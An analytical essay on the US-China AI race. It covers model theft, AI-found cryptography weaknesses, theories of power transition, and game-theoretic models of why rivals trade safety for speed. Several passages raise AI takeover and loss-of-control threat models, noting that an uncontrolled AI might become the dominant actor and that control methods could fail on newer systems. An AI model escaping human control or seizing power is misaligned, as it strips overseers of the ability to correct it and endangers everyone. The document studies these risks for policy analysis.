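The leader could also lose its advantage through theft. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If a spy copied the parameters of the best American model, China could gain years of progress in a day. Theft would be less useful during very rapid progress, because a stolen model would soon be out of date and China would have fewer chips to run it on. A company might also keep its best model for internal research, where outsiders could not distill it. Diffusion has kept China close so far,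 but it might not during an intelligence explosion, when it would matter most.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a different objection in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their economies than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the new chemistry, but the United States trained more engineers to use new machinery across its industries and grew more powerful. If AI follows this pattern, the country whose hospitals, farms and factories use it best will gain the most power. China's AI+ Initiative aims for this kind of widespread use.

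Ding's cases all involved technologies that people had to learn to use over decades. An AI system that could redesign a factory and train its staff might spread much faster. But Fearon's point about conflicting interests still applies, because a union, a regulator or a cautious manager can delay adoption even when the system works perfectly. For AI short of superintelligence, adoption probably matters more than a few months' lead in invention. This is much less certain for AI that can do nearly everything people do.

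Cyber operations largely escape the delays of production. A programme that breaks into one computer can break into a million without a factory.

### The cryptography discoveries

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, consulted it on what to disclose, and are withholding their methods.

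They did not name the algorithms. Most secure internet traffic depends on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which let computers exchange secrets and check each other's identity (Segal, *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from official guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this. Cryptographers also call a system "broken" when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still impractical.

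If the United States had a practical attack on encryption that China lacked, it could read intercepted Chinese messages, including old ones. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), and the NSA presumably does the same. Switching to new encryption would protect China's future messages but not those already recorded. The United States might also be able to forge the digital signatures that computers use to check software updates, and so get malicious code into Chinese networks. In a crisis over Taiwan, knowing what China's leaders had decided could be more useful than having several more warships.

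But the attack would not work against a launch order protected by printed codes or a network that uses a different kind of encryption, and it would not produce ships or missiles. American banks, companies and agencies rely on the same vulnerable mathematics, so the United States would have to repair its own systems before China found the attack too.

Repairs are slow because operators have to find every use of the old encryption and often replace equipment. An executive order of June 2026 sets US agencies deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for converting their most important systems and 2035 for finishing. If China took as long, some of its systems would stay exposed for years. Yet on 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move. China can read that warning too, so the US government gave up some of its chance to spy to protect its own side.

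The head start may also be short. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests a third could as well. Unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* say that the NSA had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and that Anthropic has held back such work since October. This suggests that Anthropic had made its discovery by then. If Chinese models are three to seven months behind, they might become capable of a similar discovery between January and May 2027. This estimate is rough because the American models were unreleased and may be further ahead than published ones.

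Researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities have provided some direct evidence of Chinese ability. They credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data from future computers (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026)). This shows that Chinese models are useful for security research, but not that they could find the mathematical weaknesses the American companies reported.

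The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. These rules might keep a discovery secret for longer, but they would not bind Chinese laboratories, and a long American pause could even let China catch up. Soghoian also notes that the NSA may already have known about the weaknesses, in which case AI only made an old American secret easier for others to discover.

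### Does uneven growth lead to war?

A lead in AI can be dangerous even if the country that holds it never uses it. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Scholars since Thucydides have thought that such fears of a rival's growing power cause wars.

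The political scientist A. F. K. Organski developed this idea into power-transition theory in 1958. Countries industrialise at different times and speeds, so a challenger sometimes catches up with the dominant state. Organski argued that war is most likely when the two are nearly equal and the challenger resents the rules the dominant state has made. This contradicted the common view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. Graham Allison later popularised a similar idea as the "Thucydides Trap". He counted 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war.

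Organski's theory implies that a larger American lead in AI would make war less likely, while a Chinese breakthrough would be more dangerous. The United States is both the dominant state and the leader in AI, so extending its lead would move the two countries further from equality. Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argues instead that strong states start major wars when they expect a steep decline. If he is right, a growing American lead could also be dangerous if it convinced China that its position would only get worse.

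Fearon's earlier work on the causes of war explains why such a state might fight when a deal would be better for both. In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 100 points. Today each has a 50% chance of winning a war and would lose 10 points by fighting, win or lose, so the declining state can expect 40 points from war. Next year its chance of winning will be 10%, and it could expect nothing from war. The rising state could promise to give it 40 points next year, but would have no reason to keep the promise by then, so the declining state may fight now.

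Nuclear weapons change the result. If war would cost the declining state 200 points, fighting today is worth minus 150, and even getting nothing next year is better. The logic still works if leaders expect a limited war, or think that losing the AI race would be as bad as a nuclear one. (The question of whether they would attack a rival's AI programme comes later.)

Critics doubt that the historical pattern exists. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino argued in 2009 that power transitions are rare, seldom result from uneven economic growth and have mostly been peaceful. The American economy overtook Britain's in the nineteenth century without a war between the two countries. Allison's count also depends on which cases he included and how he classified them. With so few cases, and almost none between nuclear powers, the theory can't give a useful probability of war between the United States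 and China.

AI also doesn't fit the theory neatly, because industrial power shifted over decades and other countries could measure it by counting steel mills. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to measure and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore each believe they were ahead and expect to win a war. This misjudgement may be more dangerous than the shift in power itself.

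### The orders that could follow

Dominance by one state is the least likely outcome on present evidence, because all four steps would have to succeed. It would probably require AI that improves itself very quickly, a large advantage in chips, tight secrecy and some way around nuclear deterrence. The government would also have to control the companies that built the AI. The US government might not have that control. It spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, a small fraction of private investment. Segal describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If no government or company could control the AI, the AI itself might become the dominant actor.

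The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in AI. According to Segal, the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. The two countries could stay ahead for a long time if frontier models keep getting more expensive. This would resemble the Cold War in some ways, with each power offering its allies chips and models in exchange for support. Amodei has proposed a version of this, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead and shares the benefits with countries that support its strategy.

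Segal reports that middle powers such as the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states want to control one important part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or data centres, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. They also hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it. If ordinary adoption drives growth, a country with good schools could do very well with a model developed elsewhere. But Segal warns that the middle powers may never catch up if AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

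Wide diffusion of AI would suit them better, but it would also give more states and groups the means to attack. Ferguson expects many second-tier powers to acquire serious drone forces, because the designs, chips and open-weight models are already widely available. He still thinks AI favours large countries, which can build more drones and the data centres to direct them. He expects Western Europe and Russia to lose ground. Fearon worries more about terrorists and other small groups, who could use AI to make biological weapons and are harder to deter than states.

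These orders could coexist. Two countries might lead in frontier AI while dozens used slightly older models in their factories and armies, and nuclear states such as North Korea remained hard to coerce. The position of the middle powers depends heavily on whether Chinese companies continue to publish their models, since the leading American companies keep theirs closed and could cut off access in a dispute.

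## Why would rivals accept risks that neither wants?

A catastrophic AI accident would hurt both the United States and China, so both have good reason to be careful. But care takes time, and a developer that spends longer on safety may lose to one that spends less. Two rivals can therefore take risks that both would rather avoid. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. The models use invented or assumed numbers, so they can't predict how likely a catastrophe is, but they help identify which conditions push rivals to take more risk.

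### The trade-off between safety and speed

A company with a finished model can release it now or spend two more months looking for hidden faults. The chips running those tests can't train its next model at the same time. This trade-off applies to work such as a long search for a dangerous flaw that may not exist. Some safety work doesn't set a company back in the race, since an assistant that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell.

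The US government faced an extreme version of this choice in the Manhattan Project. As Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test, in July 1945. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to building its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. But fear of Germany can't fully explain the decision, because Germany surrendered two months before the test.

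*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses invented scores to set out the usual case for racing, which it rejects. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 points against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and get 2 points when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The model treats racing as a yes-or-no choice, but real developers choose how many precautions to give up.

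### How much safety a leader can afford

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice. (A journal published the paper in 2016.) Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and four quantities matter:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building the AI, before it takes any precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum.
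- **Safety level** runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). It is also the probability that the AI works as intended if that team wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.
- **Lead** is the best team's capability minus the second-best team's. Here it is in units of capability, not months.
- **Enmity** is how bad it is to lose the race, compared with a disaster. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

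Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team that is 0.1 behind can catch up by lowering its safety level by 0.1. Each team values winning with a working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without losing. If its safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − lead. The second team would then win an AI that works with a probability of about *s* − lead, so winning is worth that much to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − enmity) × *s* to the second team. It would rather lose safely than win riskily as long as

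(1 − enmity) × *s* ≥ *s* − lead.

This simplifies to *s* ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1.

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead 0.1 | Safety 0.2, disaster risk 80% | Safety 0.1, disaster risk 90% |
| Lead 0.4 | Safety 0.8, disaster risk 20% | Safety 0.4, disaster risk 60% |

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2. The second team could win by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.1, but winning that way would be worth only about 0.1 to it. Losing is also worth 0.1 (half of 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake.

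If both teams took full precautions, their expected payoffs would be five times higher, rising from 0.2 to 1 for the leader and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second team. But if only the leader took full precautions, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.9, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9. The leader knows this, so it lowers its own safety level first.

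In this model, a side's enmity depends on what it believes a lead is worth. If Chinese leaders think an American victory would only make China somewhat poorer than America, their enmity is low. If they expect the winner to dominate the loser forever, their enmity is close to 1. They would act on that belief even if nuclear weapons made such dominance very unlikely.

Sharing the prize would reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose that enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and the teams regard a gift to these causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625, and a team with a lead of 0.4 can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.64. This works only if the losers trust the winner to pay. A company with superintelligence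 might be able to ignore a court, and a government with superintelligence would have even less to fear from one.

### What rivals know about each other

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If teams' capabilities are random, the best team's average lead over the second-best shrinks from a third of the maximum capability with two teams to a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. The US–China contest is between two countries, but several American companies and about a dozen Chinese developers are building advanced models.

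The paper's more surprising result is that information can be dangerous. The table below shows the results of the paper's formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, so differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as giving up all precautions.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
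| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability can relax if it is strong and will gamble if it is weak. The winner is reckless only when every team is weak, which is fairly rare. When everybody's position is public, the winner is reckless whenever the top two are close, and two strong teams can be just as close as two weak ones. (The two lower figures for five teams differ by only half a percentage point.)

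Public information can also lower the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. Rivals who dislike each other less need a smaller lead before they stop cutting corners, so they benefit more often from learning that their capabilities are far apart.

In this model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax this assumption for two states in the version of their model published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024. They vary how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has more reason to give up safety for an advantage when luck is less likely to cancel it.

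Decisiveness also affects whether public information about capabilities reduces risk. Such information leads states to compete less if they are far apart but to cut corners if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the added corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In less decisive races, public information reduces risk. The race is never more dangerous when states know neither their own capability nor their rival's than when each knows only its own.

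They illustrate this with historical examples. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists began to keep their results secret and the government spent far more. In the space race, President Eisenhower gave satellites a low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. By contrast, South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, and this did not set off a similar race.

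These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and other cases count against it. Soviet secrecy, for instance, helped make the missile gap believable. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

Public benchmarks and open-weight AI models give both countries a fair idea of how close they are, but either could have unreleased models that are better than the other expects. If the race is highly decisive, this is a bad combination, because each side knows the other is close and can imagine it is even closer. Nobody has found a way to measure decisiveness, though, so we can't use the theory to determine whether the two governments should reveal more or less.

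Armstrong's model counts only the winner's precautions, but a country losing the AI race could also cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's matter too, because the benefit of being careful then depends partly on what others do. With enmity of 0.8 and no information about capabilities, safety levels fall by up to 40% if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

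### The prize and the harm to others

The length of a race also affects whether rivals accept risks. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers who skip precautions work faster but risk a setback that costs them everything they have gained. Suppose that skipping precautions makes them 1.5 times as fast and that the final prize is large and close. When the chance of a setback is above 33%, they would all do better if everyone were careful. But developers who copy the most successful strategy keep skipping precautions until the chance reaches 78%, because a reckless developer facing a careful one can take the whole prize instead of sharing it. If the prize is far away, smaller gains along the way matter more, and careful developers do better.

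*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why competing laboratories go too fast. The paper models three laboratories in one country, from the point at which AI can automate the engineering work in AI research to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

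Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer at each level, exposed to that level's dangers. Under Gan's main assumptions, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the extra exposure increases it, so slowing down is safer.

Three racing laboratories take 18 months. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that maximised their total expected payoff, they would take 69 months. The catastrophe probabilities below are either scenario inputs or calculated from them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations, not estimates.

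| | Compute spent on capability | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm it may cause | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In this model, the three laboratories go too fast for two reasons. First, they are competing for commercial leadership. A laboratory that arrives earlier improves its chance of winning only by reducing the others' chances, so if all three arrived a month earlier, nobody's chance would change. Second, a catastrophe would wipe out what all three laboratories own, but each counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total.

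How much each cause contributes depends on which one Gan removes first. If speed stops helping to win the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the laboratories first start counting all the harm, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the improvement. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and ignoring harm to others becomes the larger cause.

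Gan assumed that laboratories would spend half their compute on capability and adjusted the strength of the contest in the model until it produced that result. The calculation therefore can't show that real companies race mainly for the prize, but it does show that impatience and disregard for others would not be enough to make laboratories go that fast in the face of such a large risk.

The number of laboratories also has a large effect. Two laboratories would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would take under 15 months, with an 81% chance.

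If all three laboratories published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign rivals could also read the findings, and Gan leaves them out of this model, though a separate model of countries comes later. The common rule also ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the laboratories, so a government that counted that harm would have reason to be stricter.

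### Does a large lead buy time for safety?

Many people who want the United States to race accept that racing is dangerous. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls the control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem" and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". But he thinks the remedy is a large American lead. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because both governments would fear that if they fell months behind, they might never catch up (quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*).

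Armstrong's model supports part of this argument, since a larger lead never makes the leader less safe. But leads in that model are determined by luck. A country that has to race for its lead may give up more safety during the race than it later regains by being ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing can reduce the time available for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 48 months at a careful pace, but in 24 months if it raced. If racing also gave it a 12-month lead, and it spent all of that lead on safety, its researchers would have 36 months, 12 fewer than if it had not raced.

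Aschenbrenner's supporters have two good replies. The last 12 months might be more useful than the months lost, because researchers could study the systems they were worried about and use them as assistants. The comparison also assumes that China would have slowed down too. If China would arrive in 36 months regardless, a careful United States would lose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety research may depend on having advanced systems to study, but answer that many safeguards are political, such as laws against misuse or an agreement with China, and that better AI can't speed these up very much. They don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. The evidence that Beijing is not yet racing to build superintelligence gives this answer some support,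 but that support would be much weaker if China began to pool its chips.

The leader would also have to be willing to give up some of its lead to slow down for safety. A safety test is useful only if the developer would stop after a bad result, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing weakens the ability to stop. A government that had spent years telling its public that second place meant subjugation would find it hard to wait while China caught up. It might also lose its lead through theft before it faced that choice. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security against theft, and stopping the most capable states takes level five. Aschenbrenner also criticizes the companies' security and wants the government to fix it.

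*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) raises a different objection to the argument. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival that understood this would have reason to attack before the leader finished. It would hold back only if it didn't know what was happening or thought it could still win the race. A large American project would be hard to hide, so the United States would be safest from attack if the race were close enough for China to think it could win. But a race that close would leave no spare time for safety work.

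They also argue that a decisive lead requires AI to improve extremely fast, since otherwise the rival would keep up. Methods for controlling one generation of AI might then fail on the next, and even a large lead in capability would leave researchers very little time to invent new methods.

The second argument is stronger. The first leaves out another reason to hold back: attacking a nuclear power could be suicidal. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might expect a limited attack to stay limited, and a later section examines that risk. Both arguments also depend on the assumption of a decisive advantage. A lead too small to frighten China into attacking could still give the United States a few months for testing.

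Even a modest lead may not be safer if the rivals are hostile enough. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a lagging country that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology before it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by the same research group, in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A desperate country that can't win carefully has little to lose by taking risks. The high-enmity result contradicts the rule from Armstrong's model that a longer lead is safer, and it matters most if Chinese leaders come to believe what American advocates of racing say about dominance.

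The American lead is three to seven months on published models, too short for a delay within it to add much safety. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that delayed all three laboratories by up to 12 months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, which is still terrible. No single company holds the lead over China, so if Anthropic paused for three months, OpenAI could pass it long before any Chinese developer did. When one of Gan's laboratories slows to the rule's pace on its own, the other two slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three.

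## Does a danger shared by both sides slow the race?

An AI system that no one can control could ruin both the United States and China, whichever country built it. If so, a greater danger ought to make both countries more careful. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) takes this hopeful view, though it also quotes President Trump telling reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

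Researchers disagree about whether a shared danger would slow the race. In some models, a large enough danger gives both countries a reason to hold back, but in another, the size of the disaster makes no difference once the race has begun. Although these models use invented or assumed numbers, they help to show what leaders would have to believe before they stopped racing.

### From a dilemma to a problem of trust

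In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or accelerate by neglecting safety. One is certain to build it first. That country gets a payoff of *A*, and the other a smaller payoff of *B*, for example from using the winner's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers harm from misuse and war as well as from misaligned AI.

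Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. The tables show the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. Here the shared cost is 1:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (7 against 6) or accelerates too (5 against 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6 if both had held back.

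Now raise the shared cost to 3:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| US accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country now does better by being careful if its rival is careful (6 against 5), but it still does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates (3 against 1). Mutual caution and mutual acceleration can each last, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman likewise describe the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

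The game changes when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). In this example that threshold is 2, because coming first is worth 8 points more than coming second and accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points. The shared cost therefore has to exceed only the 2 points a country can expect to gain by accelerating, not the full 8-point advantage of coming first.

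Once a rival is accelerating, however, the size of the loss from the shared danger no longer affects a country's best choice. Joining in gains the country 2 points whether the loss is 1, 3 or 300, because it bears that loss either way. This assumes that a second reckless country adds no danger. If it added more than 2 points to the loss, holding back would be better even against a racing rival.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, models countries that can refuse to build superintelligence at all. If both refuse, nothing changes and each gets zero. A country whose rival has stopped should then stop too if the probability of doom is above a certain level:

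gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + harm from doom).

That level is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad as that. Unlike in the RAND model, the harm from losing the race doesn't affect the level, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. A mutual halt might therefore be easier to sustain than a promise by both sides to develop AGI carefully, which would still leave a winner and a loser.

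A reader of the post raised a good objection about how much a leader could personally gain. A leader who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing may see it as a chance to avoid their own death, and so might accept a risk that would be absurd for the country to take.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Each country can then encourage the other to stay careful by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates first. The threat works if AGI is probably far off and the returns from AI in the meantime are better when both are careful. It works less well when AGI is close, because there are fewer future returns to lose. An agreement between countries in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore last for years and fail shortly before AGI arrived. Each country would also need a way to detect cheating.

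*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other. Root finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

### Four ways the race could go

Unlike the RAND model, in which the countries are evenly matched, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one country be ahead. Each country either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the "winner's advantage", or nothing if the winner takes all. A disaster harms both countries by an amount that can be greater than 1. It can therefore be worse than total defeat, whereas in the Armstrong model the two are equally bad when enmity is at its highest.

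Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, while one that pauses and wins has none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. But these answers were about advanced AI in general, not about how much danger racing adds, so the 15% is a rough judgement.

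The model has four outcomes:

- **Both race.** They fear losing more than they fear a disaster.
- **Both pause if they trust each other.** Each would rather pause, but only if the other does.
- **Only the laggard races.** The leader expects to win anyway and pauses, which gives the laggard a chance to overtake it.
- **Both pause.** The disaster is so bad that they don't need to trust each other.

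The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the winner takes all and luck plays a fairly small part. It shows how bad a disaster must be for each outcome, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's capability, so a country that is behind by 0.1 can catch up by racing, but one that is behind by 0.2 also needs luck.

| Outcome | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
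|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
| Both pause if they trust each other | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Only the laggard races | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose leaders think a disaster would be three times as bad as victory would be good. If their countries are evenly matched, they will pause only if they trust each other. If one country leads by 0.2, it will pause on its own and the other will race, because racing raises the trailing country's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of disaster is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

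A large lead helps in this model because the leader can stop without needing a promise from its rival. But nobody knows how to convert the real American lead of a few months into the model's units, so we can't use the table to predict which outcome to expect.

Countries are more willing to pause when winning gives them a smaller advantage. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries that trust each other will pause once the harm from a disaster reaches 0.8. Without trust, they will pause once it exceeds 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence helps even more. It lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 with trust and from 8.9 to 2.2 without it, because cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins.

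If racing carried a 30% risk instead of the assumed 15%, evenly matched countries that trusted each other would pause above a cost of 0.6, but neither would pause against a racing rival until the cost reached 21. The second threshold is higher because giving up more safety gains a country more speed in this model, so a country that pauses alone falls further behind.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries about catastrophic risks, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that the worry has spread, but the likelihood of a pause also depends on how much leaders expect to gain from winning the race.

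Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the winner-takes-all version of the model, evenly matched countries would always race if their leaders thought defeat was as bad as a disaster.

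### Why the danger might cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, concludes that even an enormous disaster would not deter a country in a race that is already under way. In Tan's model, the first country to deploy AGI takes a prize worth *V* if the AI works as intended, which has a probability of *p*. If the AI fails, both countries suffer a loss of *D*. Deploying costs *I*. If the other country gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

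Deploy first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − *p*)*D*

Both lines include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − *p*)*D*, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves *pV* − *I*. A country therefore gains by deploying first whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of success is 50% and deploying costs 10.

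| Loss from disaster | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 40 |

Both options are terrible, but deploying first is always 40 points better. With a possible loss of 200, a country without a rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 220, while a country in a race would deploy if it were worth more than 20. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because countries in it deploy AI even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. If the possible loss rises to 2,000, the region runs from 20 to 2,020.

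Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. But a country that holds off on deploying AGI could still be destroyed by its rival's accident. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, calls the shared risk a "cost of doing business".

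The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters, because a country whose AI fails doesn't win the prize. If the chance of success falls from 50% to 30%, the gain from going first falls from 40 to 20. If the chance of success is below 10%, neither country would want to go first. With a much larger prize, countries would keep racing until failure was almost certain.

### Can a country escape its rival's disaster by waiting?

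The danger cancels out only if the disaster would be equally bad and equally likely whichever country deploys first. Equal harm is plausible if the AI could take over the world or cause human extinction, but less so for an accident that mainly wrecks the developer's own networks or power grid. In the example above, if the waiting country would suffer only half the loss, it would do better to wait once the full loss exceeded 160. Tan acknowledges that countries may face different losses but leaves that case for later work.

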